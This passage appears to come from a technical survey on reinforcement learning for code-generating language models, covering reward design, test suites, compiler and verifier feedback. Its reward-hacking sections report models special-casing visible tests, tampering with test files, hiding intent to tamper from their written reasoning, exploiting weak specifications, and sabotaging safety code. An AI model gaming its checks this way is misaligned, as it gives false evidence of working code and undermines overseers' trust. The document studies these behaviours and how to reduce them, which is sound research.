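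R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The reward explains only part of these changes, although DeepSeek presented the reasoning as emerging from the reward alone. The team also doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at update 8,200, and accuracy and length both jumped at that point. The pretraining text already contained many examples of written reasoning, in worked mathematics and code and in web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

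Its own reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team built R1 in four stages. They fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand readable solutions, which gave a model they call Dev1. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science and logic turned Dev1 into Dev2. This stage added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered coding scores when the team tried it on a 7B model. They then sampled about 600,000 correct reasoning answers, mostly from the reinforcement-trained model, added 200,000 other examples and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set to get Dev3. A last round of reinforcement learning produced R1. (For small models, DeepSeek found distillation from R1 more effective than training them this way directly.)

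The coding problems for reinforcement learning were 17,000 contest questions and 8,000 bug fixes from GitHub, though a table in the same preprint gives 17,000 as the total for both. The scores date from early 2025, and current models score far higher. DeepSeek-V3, in the first row, is the ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same base. Aider-Polyglot is a set of exercises in several programming languages, and the model must write its edits in a fixed format.

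| Model | LiveCodeBench (%) | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Aider-Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.2 | 1134 | 42.0 | 49.6 |
| R1-Zero | 50.0 | 1444 | 43.2 | 12.2 |
| Dev1 (first fine-tuning) | 57.5 | 1534 | 39.6 | 6.7 |
| Dev2 (first RL stage) | 63.5 | 1687 | 44.6 | 25.6 |
| Dev3 (second fine-tuning) | 64.6 | 1746 | 45.6 | 44.8 |
| R1 (second RL stage) | 65.9 | 2029 | 49.2 | 53.3 |

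R1 beat V3 by 30 points on LiveCodeBench but by only 7 on SWE-bench Verified and 4 on Aider-Polyglot. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that software engineering tasks take so long to evaluate that they slow the whole training loop, so the team did little large-scale reinforcement learning on them. Supervised examples also contributed much of the improvement. Aider-Polyglot rose 19 points between Dev2 and Dev3, when the team added data on code engineering. The preprint calls the last stage's coding gains marginal, which fits the change on LiveCodeBench, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points.

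DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because the policy learns to exploit their weaknesses during long training, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute. Such exploitation occurred in one of its experiments, where the reward from a helpfulness model kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek still needed reward models to train R1 on general requests, but it used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 updates.

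### Where the tests come from

Contest sites publish their problems but usually don't release the full official tests. *CodeContests+* (2025) names this as the main obstacle to turning public problems into training data. DeepSeek lacked the full tests for the 5,151 Codeforces problems and 2,504 AtCoder problems it collected for R1's first fine-tuning stage. It had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write small programs that generate test inputs, including some large enough to make slow solutions time out. It then used real submissions to filter the tests, removing any on which correct submissions gave a wrong output and selecting from the rest tests that incorrect submissions failed.

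Generated inputs can also break the problem's rules. If a problem specifies a sorted list and the generator supplies an unsorted one, a correct program that relies on the order will fail. *CodeContests+* notes that such invalid tests can make correct programs fail and incorrect ones pass. It therefore pairs every generator with a validator, a second program that checks whether an input follows the rules. The resulting collection has 11,636 problems with about 100 tests each.

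*CodeHacker* (2026) measures a test suite by its true positive rate, the share of correct programs that pass, and its true negative rate, the share of incorrect programs that fail. Improving one can worsen the other. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), extra generated tests for one hard problem cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 20.28% to 3.00%, but also cut the share of correct programs that passed from 100% to 80.52%. The paper kept these tests because manual inspection suggested that the original suite had missed many of the problem's subtleties. Some of the "correct" programs may therefore have been wrong. The paper rejected the new tests for another problem, where they caught a wrong program only by using inputs that took so long to process that most correct programs timed out.

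A builder should usually accept the first trade, losing some correct programs to stop the 20% from growing during training. The trade slightly reduced a right program's advantage over a wrong one in the chance of passing, from 79.7 points to 77.5, but those rates are for a fixed collection of programs, and training changes the collection. Once a wrong program passes, the update makes programs like it more common. A right program that fails only goes unrewarded, and another correct version may still pass.

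In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) design tests to catch programs that are nearly right. A language model writes many attempts at a problem, and the team keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all. The team then gives the model these faulty programs and has it write inputs that should break at least one of them. A validator removes illegal inputs, and the reference solution supplies the expected outputs. Many of the new tests catch the same faults, so the team groups them by which programs they break and takes some from every group. The method, RobustTests, produces about 200 tests per problem.

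### Running the programs

Testing a batch of 512 rollouts, the size used for R1, with 100 tests per program requires 51,200 sandbox runs. If every run reached a two-second limit, that would take 28 hours of processor time, or 13 minutes on 128 cores. Most programs finish much sooner, but a few slow ones can delay the entire batch.

DeepSeek ran the tests while its GPUs were still busy with other rollouts, which hides most of the delay when tests are short. All-or-nothing rewards also save time because the sandbox can stop at the first failure, whereas a reward for the fraction of tests passed requires running every test. On an overloaded machine, a correct program may exceed its time limit, and the policy is then penalised even though its code is right.

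### Choosing problems of the right difficulty

Problems that the policy always or never solves produce groups with identical rewards, so developers filter them out. Zhang, Yan and colleagues had Qwen3-32B try each problem in CodeContests+ ten times and kept those it solved 20% to 90% of the time, which left about 3,300 of 11,636. This filtering takes little compute, but it depends on having enough problems of medium difficulty.

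Sancaktar and colleagues used a teacher model, GPT-OSS 120B, to generate more coding problems. The teacher reads a snippet of code and writes a problem based on it. A student model attempts the problem 32 times, and the teacher receives the success rate and some sample answers before writing the next version. It makes the problem harder if the student succeeded in more than 65% of attempts, and easier if the student never succeeded. In one example, the teacher started with a dice puzzle that asked for the number of combinations that give a certain total. The student solved it in 87.5% of attempts. After the teacher limited the number of dice, the success rate fell to 25%. Six rounds of revision per snippet gave about four times as many usable problems as six independent attempts at writing one.

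Synthetic problems of this kind helped Qwen3-8B more than extra real ones did. With the same amount of training, they also improved coding results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B. None of the training problems covered mathematics, but math results improved for Llama and Qwen2.5-32B, while those for Qwen3-8B stayed level or fell slightly.

Variety in the kind of task helped more reliably. In another experiment with Qwen3-8B, the team compared training on 20,000 program-writing problems with training on a mixture of 5,000 problems from each of four types: writing a program, predicting an output, finding an input that gives a stated output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. The mixture did clearly better on the mathematics benchmarks Math500 and AIME 2024. On LiveCodeBench, its pass@1 was slightly lower and its pass@10 higher. With Llama, 20,000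 mixed synthetic problems also led to better results in mathematics than 25,000 real contest problems. These models answered without writing out their reasoning first, so the results may not carry over to models like R1.

To isolate difficulty, Sancaktar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 3,036 problems from a single level at a time:

| Level | Student's success rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81–91% | Fast early gains, then overfitting to easy problems |
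| Medium | 41–59% | Slower start; as good or better overall, and better on harder problems |
| Hard | 5–16% | Slow learning; weaker on code, competitive in mathematics |

Part of the reason is how often every rollout in a group receives the same reward. With eight rollouts, this happens in under 1% of groups at a 50% success rate, but in 30% at 86% and 43% at 10%. However, the success rates came from GPT-OSS in its low-effort mode, and a problem of medium difficulty for that model may be quite hard for an 8B one, so it is better to measure difficulty with the policy being trained.

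Once the problems are suitable, their order seems to matter less. A *curriculum* is a schedule that changes the mix of problems during training. With the usual easy-to-hard curriculum, the model learned quickly but did worse on harder problems, perhaps because its entropy had already fallen by the time it reached them. Starting with medium problems and moving to easier ones gave more balanced results. Starting with hard problems made results vary widely between runs. The team also built 1,012 chains of easy, medium and hard versions of the same task, so each version could prepare the model for the next. Training on these chains raised success on the harder training problems but barely changed benchmark scores. Nobody has shown that any of these schedules beats training on medium problems alone.

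### Full marks or partial credit

Suppose the task is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. The suite has ten tests, and eight of them contain no negative numbers. The program `return sum(l)` passes those eight, because the whole list then has the largest sum. It fails the two tests with negative numbers. An all-or-nothing reward gives it 0, and a reward for the fraction of tests passed gives it 0.8.

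GRPO then compares it with the rest of its group. Say that one of eight programs is correct, five add up the whole list and two crash:

| Program | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage | Fraction passed | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (1) | 1 | +2.65 | 1.0 | +1.02 |
| Adds up the whole list (5) | 0 | −0.38 | 0.8 | +0.48 |
| Crashes (2) | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | −1.70 |

With partial credit, the shortcut gets a positive advantage, and its five copies together have more than twice the correct program's effect on the update. With all-or-nothing reward, only the correct program gets a positive advantage.

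When no program in a group is correct, partial credit breaks the tie and gives the update a direction. Whether this helps depends on the partial solution. A sound algorithm that fails on an empty list needs only a small edit, but a program that adds up the whole list isn't a step towards the right algorithm. Some projects therefore use partial credit only as a warm-up on tasks that the policy cannot yet solve.

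Zhang, Yan and colleagues tried a compromise. A program earns 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and one tenth of the fraction passed for passing some. The shortcut above would earn 0.08, and its advantage in the same group of eight would be −0.23. But even this small partial reward can reinforce the shortcut. In a group of six shortcuts and two crashes, dividing by the standard deviation gives each shortcut an advantage of +0.58, the same as it would get from a reward of 0.8.

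The same rescaling also helps when some generated tests are wrong, which was the main reason for giving partial credit. If one bad test out of 200 rejects every correct program, those programs still score higher than the others in their group with partial credit, and normalisation restores the full difference. In practice the effect was small. Qwen3-32B reached 68.39% on LiveCodeBench with partial credit and 67.84% without it. That difference amounts to one or two problems on a set of 279, the size of the set Yue and colleagues used for the same months. All-or-nothing reward is the sensible default when the policy already solves some of the problems.

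### Right programs that fail and wrong programs that pass

A test suite can fail a correct program (a false negative) or pass a wrong one (a false positive). *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in SWE-Gym, a training dataset of real GitHub issues. Like most such datasets, SWE-Gym accepted a task if the original code failed the tests and the human fix passed them. That check cannot show whether a different correct fix would pass.

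Two language models judged every check in the tests that a fix must turn from failing to passing. A check counted against a task only if a model also wrote a reasonable alternative fix that the test rejected when run. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes. One test called a private function that the issue never mentioned. In another task, after the team added one sentence stating the missing requirement, a 9B model went from no successes in eight attempts to seven. Two human checkers both agreed with 33 of 45 flagged checks, so the true rate may be somewhat lower.

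The errors were most common in tasks that looked hard. In a training sample, 74% of the tasks that the 9B model never solved had a test with such an error, against 20% of those it sometimes solved. Human labels from an independent project showed a similar gap, 61% against 21%. A task with a zero success rate may therefore be broken rather than difficult, in which case a curriculum that leads up to it would be wasted effort.

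The harmful tasks are those with a faulty test that the policy sometimes passes. The test rejects some correct fixes over a detail missing from the issue, so the update favours lucky guesses. These tasks supplied about a fifth of all the groups from which the model could learn, and a filter on success rates keeps them. Deleting the unsolved tasks does not solve the problem, because their groups contain only failures, which waste compute but teach the policy nothing false.

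Zhang, Xu and colleagues then trained the 9B model with GRPO on 512 original tasks and on 512 audited tasks of matching difficulty. Across three runs on each set, training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Dropping the never-solved tasks brought no such gain. The gains from the audited tasks were modest but required no extra training.

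False positives were common at every level of difficulty. At least 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong, and for another 37% the two judging models did not both classify the patch as correct. A patch counted as wrong only if it broke behaviour that the human fix preserved. This excluded incomplete fixes, so the real share is probably higher.

Contest data has the same defects. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) deliberately added faulty problems to its training set in two experiments. In one, wrong programs could pass the tests; in the other, the tests were unreliable or rejected the official solution. Both kinds of error harmed training, with effects ranging from an early plateau to complete collapse. The paper also found wrong programs that passed all the tests selected for DeepCoder's data but failed the official ones, although DeepCoder's makers had described their selection as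 strict.

### Special-casing and tampering

A wrong program that passes its tests may be a real attempt at the task that is nearly correct. In *reward hacking*, the program is written to pass the check without attempting the task. One form is special-casing, where the program checks for the visible examples and returns their answers. Another is tampering, where the policy changes the tests or the problem statement.

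Special-casing is hard to distinguish from an ordinary bug, since both can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. *SimHack* (2026) counts a program as a hack only if it passes every example in the prompt and fails all the other tests. This avoids labelling a partly correct algorithm as a hack, but it misses some real hacks. For example, a program that memorises the examples and otherwise answers "no" will pass about half the hidden tests of a yes-or-no problem.

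*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that makes tampering easy to count. The policy must combine a given set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. It can edit two files, one containing the problem and the other the test. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check the arithmetic against the original problem, so they know exactly which passes are false.

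The researchers trained eight instruction-tuned models with GRPO. Two learned to hack the test, and the other six got better at the real task. The researchers then repeated the training, but first distilled each model from OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept every o4-mini answer that passed the test, including the 1.2% that passed by tampering. After this step, several models that had not hacked before began to do so within 100 updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended with tampering in 96% of its answers, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. The policy also learned a particular way of hacking from the examples. It nearly always disabled the check, whereas a 3B model that had discovered hacking on its own changed the problem.

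The habit spread to other tasks. The researchers gave the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests and no access to the test file. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that special-cased them was:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% |

For Qwen3-8B, the figure was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. A language model did the labelling and agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the increases are too large to be labelling noise. The models could not tamper here and special-cased instead, which Khalifa and colleagues interpret as a general disposition to exploit the reward. Part of the special-casing may instead reflect weaker programming, which long training on an arithmetic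 game could have caused, since a model that cannot solve a problem can still copy the visible answers.

Larger models show similar behaviour in more realistic settings. Khalifa and colleagues summarise work by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in which a reasoning model first tampered openly with its tests, then kept doing so under further training pressure without revealing the intention in its written reasoning. They also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, whose models learned to hack coding tasks and then sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings. On ImpossibleBench, where no honest solution can pass the tests, frontier models passed up to 76% of the time on realistic variants.

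### What reduces reward hacking

Tampering has the simplest remedy, which is to keep the tests where the policy cannot write to them. If that isn't possible, the trainer can compare the test files before and after each rollout and reduce the reward if they have changed. Khalifa and colleagues found that such penalties brought tampering below 20% while the model kept improving at the real task. The penalties also reduced special-casing elsewhere, from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. Strictly banning test edits in the prompt suppressed tampering, but the model's true success rate fell to zero as well.

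When the researchers removed the tampered answers, 1.2% of the supervised data, before fine-tuning, hacking stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning, and true success reached about 78%, the highest of any variant. Anyone who distils from a stronger model should therefore check its answers with something better than the test they already passed.

Special-casing is no longer rewarded when the reward depends on tests that the policy cannot see, as in the setup of Gehring and colleagues. The hidden tests must also be good enough to reject the shortcut, and the evidence on this is mixed. Zhang, Yan and colleagues used RobustTests to raise Qwen3-32B's LiveCodeBench score to 67.84%, compared with 65.41% using the ordinary CodeContests+ tests, before adding any partial credit. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) compared training Qwen3-4B on its own generated tests with training on public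 ones, and reports that its tests gave longer-lasting gains on medium and hard problems. It also changed the sandbox, so the tests may not account for the whole difference.

For real software issues, Zhang, Xu and colleagues added 493 tests that caught a quarter of the known false positives. The training reward on the affected tasks fell by 13 points, but scores on new tasks did not change detectably. The reward fell by about as much when the team applied the new tests to patches from a model trained without them, so the policy trained with them had apparently not learned to avoid the mistakes. This may be because three quarters of the known false positives still earned full reward. Contest problems also state exactly what the output must be, which makes a strong test suite much easier to write.

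Since no test suite is complete, it helps to keep a second one out of training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) rewards the policy with an evaluator that has known gaps and uses a strict evaluator only for auditing. The same arrangement works in ordinary projects, with the best available tests reserved for auditing. A growing difference between the two pass rates is a reason to stop the run. *SimHack* also samples 256 or more attempts per problem before training starts, to measure how often the model already hacks the reward.

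## Feedback from compilers, solvers and provers

A test suite shows whether a program works, or at most how many tests it passes. Other tools can also locate the fault. A compiler lists the lines it cannot translate, a proof checker marks the first invalid step, and a program verifier identifies the property it failed to establish. In several projects, researchers have turned such reports into rewards, hoping that a policy learns faster if the update concentrates on the faulty tokens.

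### RLSF: one reward per token

*RLSF* (Jha, Jana and colleagues, 2024) calls this approach reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback. The policy writes something in a formal language, such as a program, an equation or a molecular formula. A tool checks it and returns a *certificate*, which here means any report that identifies what is wrong, such as a list of compiler errors. A reward function converts the certificate into one number for each token of the answer, and the algorithm uses these numbers to update the policy.

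The tool must check parts of the answer separately, such as individual lines or characters. Training uses only the tool's output, so an ordinary compiler is enough. An interpreter for the logic language Prolog or a record of a program's intermediate states can also provide this feedback.

Jha and colleagues used PPO, in which every token has its own advantage. In the standard version,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(t+1) − V(t)

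Aₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at token t, V(t) is the value model's forecast of the reward still to come, and γ and λ are constants of at most 1 that reduce the influence of distant tokens. If the tokens of one line earn 0 where the forecast allowed for about 1 each, δ drops by about 1 at every one of them, and their advantages drop too. The team also had to modify its training library, TRL, which accepted only one reward per answer.

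GRPO cannot use a list of token rewards directly, because all tokens of a rollout share one advantage, calculated from one score. Averaging the token rewards into that score would show how much of a program is faulty but not where the fault is. A program with a faulty first line would score the same as one with an equally long faulty last line.

### The C++ reward, worked through

Suppose the task is to read a number and print its double, and the policy writes `m` where it should have written `n`:

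```
1  int n;
2  cin >> n;
3  cout << 2 * m << endl;
```

The g++ compiler reports an error in line 3. The tokens in that line get a reward of 0, and those in lines 1 and 2 get 1. The end-of-answer marker also gets 0 because the program as a whole did not compile.

If a program compiles, the environment runs its tests, and every token gets 1 + r, where r is the share of tests passed. Suppose the policy writes `n` in line 3 and the program passes three of four tests, failing on the input 2,000,000,000 because twice that number is too large for an `int`. Then r is 0.75 and every token gets 1.75, including `int`, the token at fault. The feedback is therefore detailed only for code that doesn't compile. When code compiles but gives wrong answers, all its tokens get the same score, as in GRPO.

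The location can be misleading even for compile errors. If line 1 were missing, g++ would flag line 2, where `n` first appears, and correct tokens would get a reward of 0. Without discounting, the total reward also favours longer programs, because each additional token in a fault-free line adds at least 1.

### Results on pseudo-code

The main experiment used SPoC, a dataset of C++ solutions to Codeforces problems, with pseudo-code written by crowd workers who described every line in English. The model gets the pseudo-code and must write the program. This is closer to translation than to problem solving, since the pseudo-code already contains the algorithm. Jha and colleagues trained on 14,548 pairs of pseudo-code and program, and tested on 1,778 pairs from 158 other problems.

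They first fine-tuned three small models on the reference programs. They then ran reinforcement learning from each fine-tuned model, once with RLSF's reward and once with a yes-or-no reward for compiling. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of compiling programs that also passed every test.

| Model | Training | Compiles (%) | Pass@1 (%) | Correct if it compiles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
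| CodeGemma-2B | SFT | 11.3 | 9.0 | 80 |
| | SFT + yes-or-no reward | 54.9 | 12.8 | 23 |
| | SFT + RLSF | 64.0 | 28.8 | 45 |
| Stable Code 3B | SFT | 12.0 | 10.0 | 83 |
| | SFT + yes-or-no reward | 48.4 | 9.2 | 19 |
| | SFT + RLSF | 54.3 | 16.1 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | SFT | 2.2 | 1.6 | 74 |
| | SFT + yes-or-no reward | 20.0 | 3.9 | 19 |
| | SFT + RLSF | 38.9 | 14.5 | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 29.1 | 21.0 | 72 |

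Jha and colleagues credit the token-level feedback for RLSF's lead over the yes-or-no reward. But RLSF's reward also depended on the tests, whereas the yes-or-no reward depended only on compilation. The last column suggests that much of the 16-point difference in pass@1 may come from the test results. Under the yes-or-no reward, CodeGemma's programs compiled five times as often as before, but most of the additional programs that compiled were wrong, as one would expect if wrong programs receive full reward as long as they compile.

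The compilation column is a fairer comparison, because both rewards target compilation. RLSF leads there by 6 to 19 points, but the lead could come from giving partial credit for fault-free lines or from showing where the faults are. The paper doesn't include the run needed to separate these explanations, which would combine the same information, the share of fault-free lines and the share of tests passed, into one score per program.

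The comparison with GPT-3.5 is even weaker. The paper describes its models as surpassing GPT-3.5, but only CodeGemma did so on pass@1. The small models had been trained on thousands of examples of this exact task, while GPT-3.5 had been given none. Without fine-tuning, none of the three small models produced a program that compiled. Because these models were built for code, the unfamiliar output format is a more likely cause than poor coding ability. Fine-tuning teaches that format, but GPT-3.5 had to infer it.

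### Chemistry and the Game of 24

In three chemistry tasks, the models wrote a molecule that fits a description, the product of a reaction, or the ingredients for a given product. The toolkit RDKit located invalid characters in the formulas, and other checks looked for errors such as atoms that appear in the product but not in the ingredients. The yes-or-no reward used the same checks as the token-level one, so this comparison is better than the one on C++. RLSF matched the reference answer more often than the yes-or-no reward for both models on all three tasks, by 3.6 to 10.9 percentage points. The largest gain was for Mistral 7B, which predicted the product of a reaction correctly 21.3% of the time with RLSF and 10.4% with the yes-or-no reward.

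The Game of 24 asks for an equation that uses each of four given numbers once to make 24. Llama 2 7B solved 1 of 100 test puzzles before training, 1 after training with a yes-or-no reward and 26 after training with RLSF. A model that almost never succeeds gets almost no positive reward from a yes-or-no check, but RLSF's token-level rewards give it credit for the parts that are right. GPT-4, using the same search procedure without further training, solved 69.

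Jha and colleagues claim improvements only on these specific tasks and explicitly disclaim any gain in general reasoning.

### Adding locations to GRPO

Later projects modified GRPO to use the locations of errors, and some ran the control experiments that RLSF lacks. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) uses Lean, a proof assistant in which a proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. Lean accepts or rejects the whole proof and also marks the tactics that fail.

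The method keeps GRPO's usual advantage and adds a second term at the first token of each tactic. This term is the tactic's reward minus the share of proofs in the group that succeeded. A tactic's reward is 1 if the proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the reward is −0.05 for tactics before the first error and −0.1 from that error onwards, because everything after an error builds on an invalid step.

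Take a group of eight proofs of which two succeed. The usual advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, and the success rate is 0.25.

| First token of a tactic | Usual advantage | Added term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a successful proof | +1.73 | +0.75 | +2.48 |
| In a failed proof, before the error | −0.58 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| In a failed proof, from the error on | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

The added term differs by only 0.05 between valid and invalid steps, so most of it gives extra weight to the choice of tactic, wherever the error is. The error's location matters more when all eight proofs fail, because the usual advantages are then zero. The tactics still get −0.05 or −0.1, so the group still contributes to training.

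The gains were small. On MiniF2F, a set of competition problems, the 7B model STP-Lean solved 56.7% within 64 attempts before this training, 57.9% after ordinary GRPO and 59.2% with the added term. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate mathematics problems, all three figures were about 19%. Kim and Yun also tried giving every tactic in a failed proof the same penalty, so that location no longer mattered, while keeping the rest of the method. This lowered the ProofNet score by about one point and made no consistent difference on MiniF2F. Applying the term to a tactic's first token worked better than spreading it over the whole tactic (59.2% against 57.8% on MiniF2F), probably because the first token names the tactic and so determines what follows.

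*BoT-GRPO* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit, mainly in speed. It trained 3B and 4B models to write web pages with React, a JavaScript library. Each program got an overall score, and lines flagged by the compiler, a style checker or a judging language model got a penalty that faded out over the three lines on either side. The method then standardised the rewards of all tokens in the group together, with each program counting equally regardless of length. The GRPO baseline used the same overall score without the line penalties, so the comparison is close to the control missing from the C++ experiment.

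With line penalties, Qwen2.5-3B passed an 80% compile rate by step 40, while with plain GRPO it only approached that rate near step 90. DAPO and GSPO took 65 to 70 steps and ended at compile rates similar to those with line penalties. Each configuration ran only once, so the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

A compiler cannot locate the error in code that compiles but gives wrong answers. For such code, Yang and colleagues relied on the language model's judgement of which lines did the most harm. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (2026) proposes comparing the program's execution with that of a reference solution and assigning the advantage to the tokens where the executions first diverge. This method requires a reference solution, and because a correct program can execute differently from the reference, a divergence can indicate an error only if the program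 has failed its tests.

The compute needed for detailed feedback depends on its source. A common way to score an intermediate step is to let the model continue from it many times and count how often it succeeds. In one setting in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), these continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tok, ordinary GRPO could make 584 updates, compared with only 50 using the detailed reward, so a method that improves the model more per update can still improve it less per token. Feedback from compilers and proof checkers largely avoids this extra generation, because these tools already run to check whether the answer is right. Kim and Yun describe the overhead of their tactic scores as negligible.

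### Static analysers

A static analyser inspects code without running it. It can find faults that ordinary tests miss, such as security holes, because a test normally uses harmless inputs. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents REAL, a method that combines static analysis with tests. A program's reward is a weighted average of the share of tests it passes and a score of 1 or 0 from the analyser, with −1 for code that doesn't run.

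One of their benchmarks, SafeSQL, asks for code that queries a database. In an SQL injection attack, a user types text that changes the query itself, which works if the program pastes the text straight into the query. The analyser follows the flow of data through the program and reports any path from user input to the database without a safeguard. Here are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on the 85 test tasks, trained with PPO on each part of the reward and on both:

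| Reward | Passes tests (%) | Passes analyser (%) | Passes both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.7 | 88.2 | 58.8 |
| Tests only | 87.1 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| Analyser only | 63.5 | 100 | 63.5 |
| Tests and analyser | 85.9 | 100 | 85.9 |

The second row shows that the model mostly wrote safe queries before training on tests alone and almost never did so afterwards. Pasting in the user's text passes the tests just as well, so the reward gave the model no incentive to keep writing safe queries. The combined reward fixed this but lowered the test score by about one point. The pattern was similar but weaker on a second benchmark with a wider range of security faults, where 28.7% of programs passed both checks after training on tests alone and 61.6% after training on both.

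Yao and colleagues used the same analyser for training and for the final score, so 100% means only that the analyser found nothing. The share of flaws that analysers catch varies by benchmark. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), existing analysers flagged about 5% of the insecure programs on one benchmark. Even on a benchmark built from analysers' own warnings, they missed 6 to 20%. That study gave the warnings to models as advice, not as a reward. Some models removed the flagged pattern even when the task required it, and broke the program. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving code quality, adds that REAL measured security and maintainability on different tasks, so its results do not show both improving in the same program.

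An analyser is also a poor reward on its own, since a model can avoid warnings most easily by writing very little. In early experiments by Yao and colleagues, a model rewarded only for quality produced empty programs or comments. When Yang and colleagues dropped the language-model judge and rewarded web pages only for satisfying the compiler and style checker, the compile rate rose to about 74%, but the programs displayed blank pages.

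### What a proof guarantees

A test suite samples a program's behaviour, while a proof covers every permitted input. In Dafny, the language Tan used, the programmer writes a *specification* alongside the code. Preconditions state what the inputs must satisfy, and postconditions state what must be true of the result. For a method that finds the largest number in an array, a specification might begin:

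```
method Largest(xs: array<nat>) returns (best: nat)
  requires xs.Length > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < xs.Length ==> best >= xs[i]
```

The precondition requires a non-empty array, and the postcondition requires the result to be at least as large as every element. Dafny turns the code and specification into *proof obligations*, logical statements that must all be true if the program is correct. It passes them to an SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas about data such as numbers and arrays.

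A loop can run any number of times, so the solver cannot follow it to the end. The programmer must supply an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop and stays true after each pass. Here, the invariant is that `best` is at least as large as every element examined so far. Once the loop has examined every element, the invariant implies the postcondition. *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) describes Verus, which does the same job for Rust, also with an SMT solver. Finding the invariants is often harder for a model than writing the code.

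Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) note in *Re:Form* that the solver sometimes fails to confirm a valid specification but never accepts an invalid one. A test suite can make both kinds of error. A reward based on the verifier may therefore miss some correct programs, but it does not reward programs that violate the specification.

### Weak specifications

The specification of `Largest` is too weak, because a program that adds up the whole array also satisfies it. The sum of natural numbers is at least as large as each of them, so the proof would be valid for every input even though the program is wrong. The specification needs a second postcondition requiring `best` to be one of the elements.

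Tan's training data contained many gaps of this kind. One task, a packing puzzle, required only a result of at least 0, and the policy learned to return 0. Another task asked for the area of a farm that remains after roads are built, but its specification included a helper function that calculated the answer, so the policy called it. Tan had blocked changes to the specification and commands that switch off the verifier, but blocking such tampering does not help when the specification is weak from the start.

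Tan then had a language model rate each task's specification and difficulty, and kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. On these tasks, the score rose from 9.7% for a 7B model with one attempt per task to 31.1% for a 30B model with up to four, so the gain reflects model size and extra attempts as well as the verifier's feedback. The 30B model's starting score, 5.4%, is a better baseline. The 30B model learned little about repairing failed programs. In the training logs, 242 of its 256 successes came on the first attempt, and after a failed first attempt it often submitted an empty or nearly empty program.

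The problem is worse if the policy writes the specification itself. Yan and colleagues gave models a finished program and asked for its specification, with rewards for valid syntax and for passing the verifier. More specifications passed as training went on, but their quality fell, because the policy left out whatever was hard to prove. The team then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. The solver checks two implications:

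- the reference precondition implies the new one, so the new specification covers at least the same inputs
- for those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference one, so it promises at least as much

A policy that wrote only "`best` is at least 0" for `Largest` would fail the second check. With this reward, quality stopped falling, though a slightly smaller share of specifications passed the verifier. On 300 harder programs that chain several functions together, the 14B model's specifications passed the verifier 14.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% after supervised fine-tuning alone. Claude, a language model, generated the reference specifications, so they may also have gaps.

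People can write better specifications, but slowly. Yan and colleagues cite an earlier project in which two computer scientists needed about 220 hours for 50 beginner-level programs. *SpecRL* (2026) rewards specifications for completeness, using tests instead of a reference.

### Partial credit for proofs

Writing a program together with its proof is so hard that every attempt in a group may fail, and a pass/fail reward then gives the policy nothing to learn from. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give partial credit for the share of proof obligations that the verifier confirms. They fix the list of obligations before the attempt starts, so the policy cannot raise its score by choosing easy ones. In code generation, postconditions count most toward the reward.

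An audit checks that the specification is unchanged and that the program does not simply assume what it should prove. The scores rank the possible outcomes:

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
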